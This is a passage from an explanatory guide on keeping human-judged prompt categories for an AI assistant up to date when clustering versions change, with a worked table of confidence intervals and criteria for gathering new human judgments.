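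3. **Sort the judged prompts again.** Before a new version goes live, they should pass through it like any other prompts.
4. **Recalculate each group's judgment.** Only the judged prompts now in the group should count. A group without any has no judgment, even if it inherited a name.
5. **Review what moved.** People should read the judged prompts that changed groups and check whether the assistant would now treat them differently.
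6. **Record the version used for each answer.** This makes it possible to trace a bad answer to its judgment and return to an earlier version.

The table shows how a new version splits a category about hidden medication, which has 12 judged prompts, into three. The intervals use the variation from the earlier invented example, where *W* was 1.5 and rater noise was 1. With *m* judged prompts, the 95% interval is about ±1.96√(2.5/*m*) on the ten-point scale.

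| New group | Judged prompts | Interval | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relative has refused | 11 | ±0.9 | Keep the judgment |
| A doctor has approved hiding the pills | 1 | ±3.1 | Collect more judgments |
| The assistant can order the medicine | 0 | None | Start a new panel |

A moral graph partly avoids this problem because its edges are labeled with readable phrases instead of cluster numbers, and developers can trace each leading value to what participants said. But a new model may write different phrases for the same conversation, so developers should keep a set of test conversations and check that they still match the right contexts. Yao and colleagues similarly recommend retesting the influence of past cases whenever the model changes, because models from the same family responded differently.

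### When to ask people again

Renaming a category doesn't require new judgments, and neither does moving prompts between groups if each group still has enough judged prompts that resemble its current traffic. With the variation assumed above, about ten such prompts per group would keep the interval within one point.

A developer needs to collect new judgments when a group has too few judged prompts, when the assistant gains an ability that changes the consequences of its answer, or when a relevant law or professional standard changes. To detect slower changes in opinion, the developer should give a new panel some of the old prompts each year, with the original wording. If the ratings have moved by more than the tolerance, the developer needs to replace the old judgments, even though the prompts and groups are the same.

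Until the new judgments arrive, the assistant needs a temporary rule. For the pharmacy request, it could decline to place the order without the father's knowledge and offer to help the user talk to his doctor. The developer should label this rule temporary and keep it out of the record of people's judgments.
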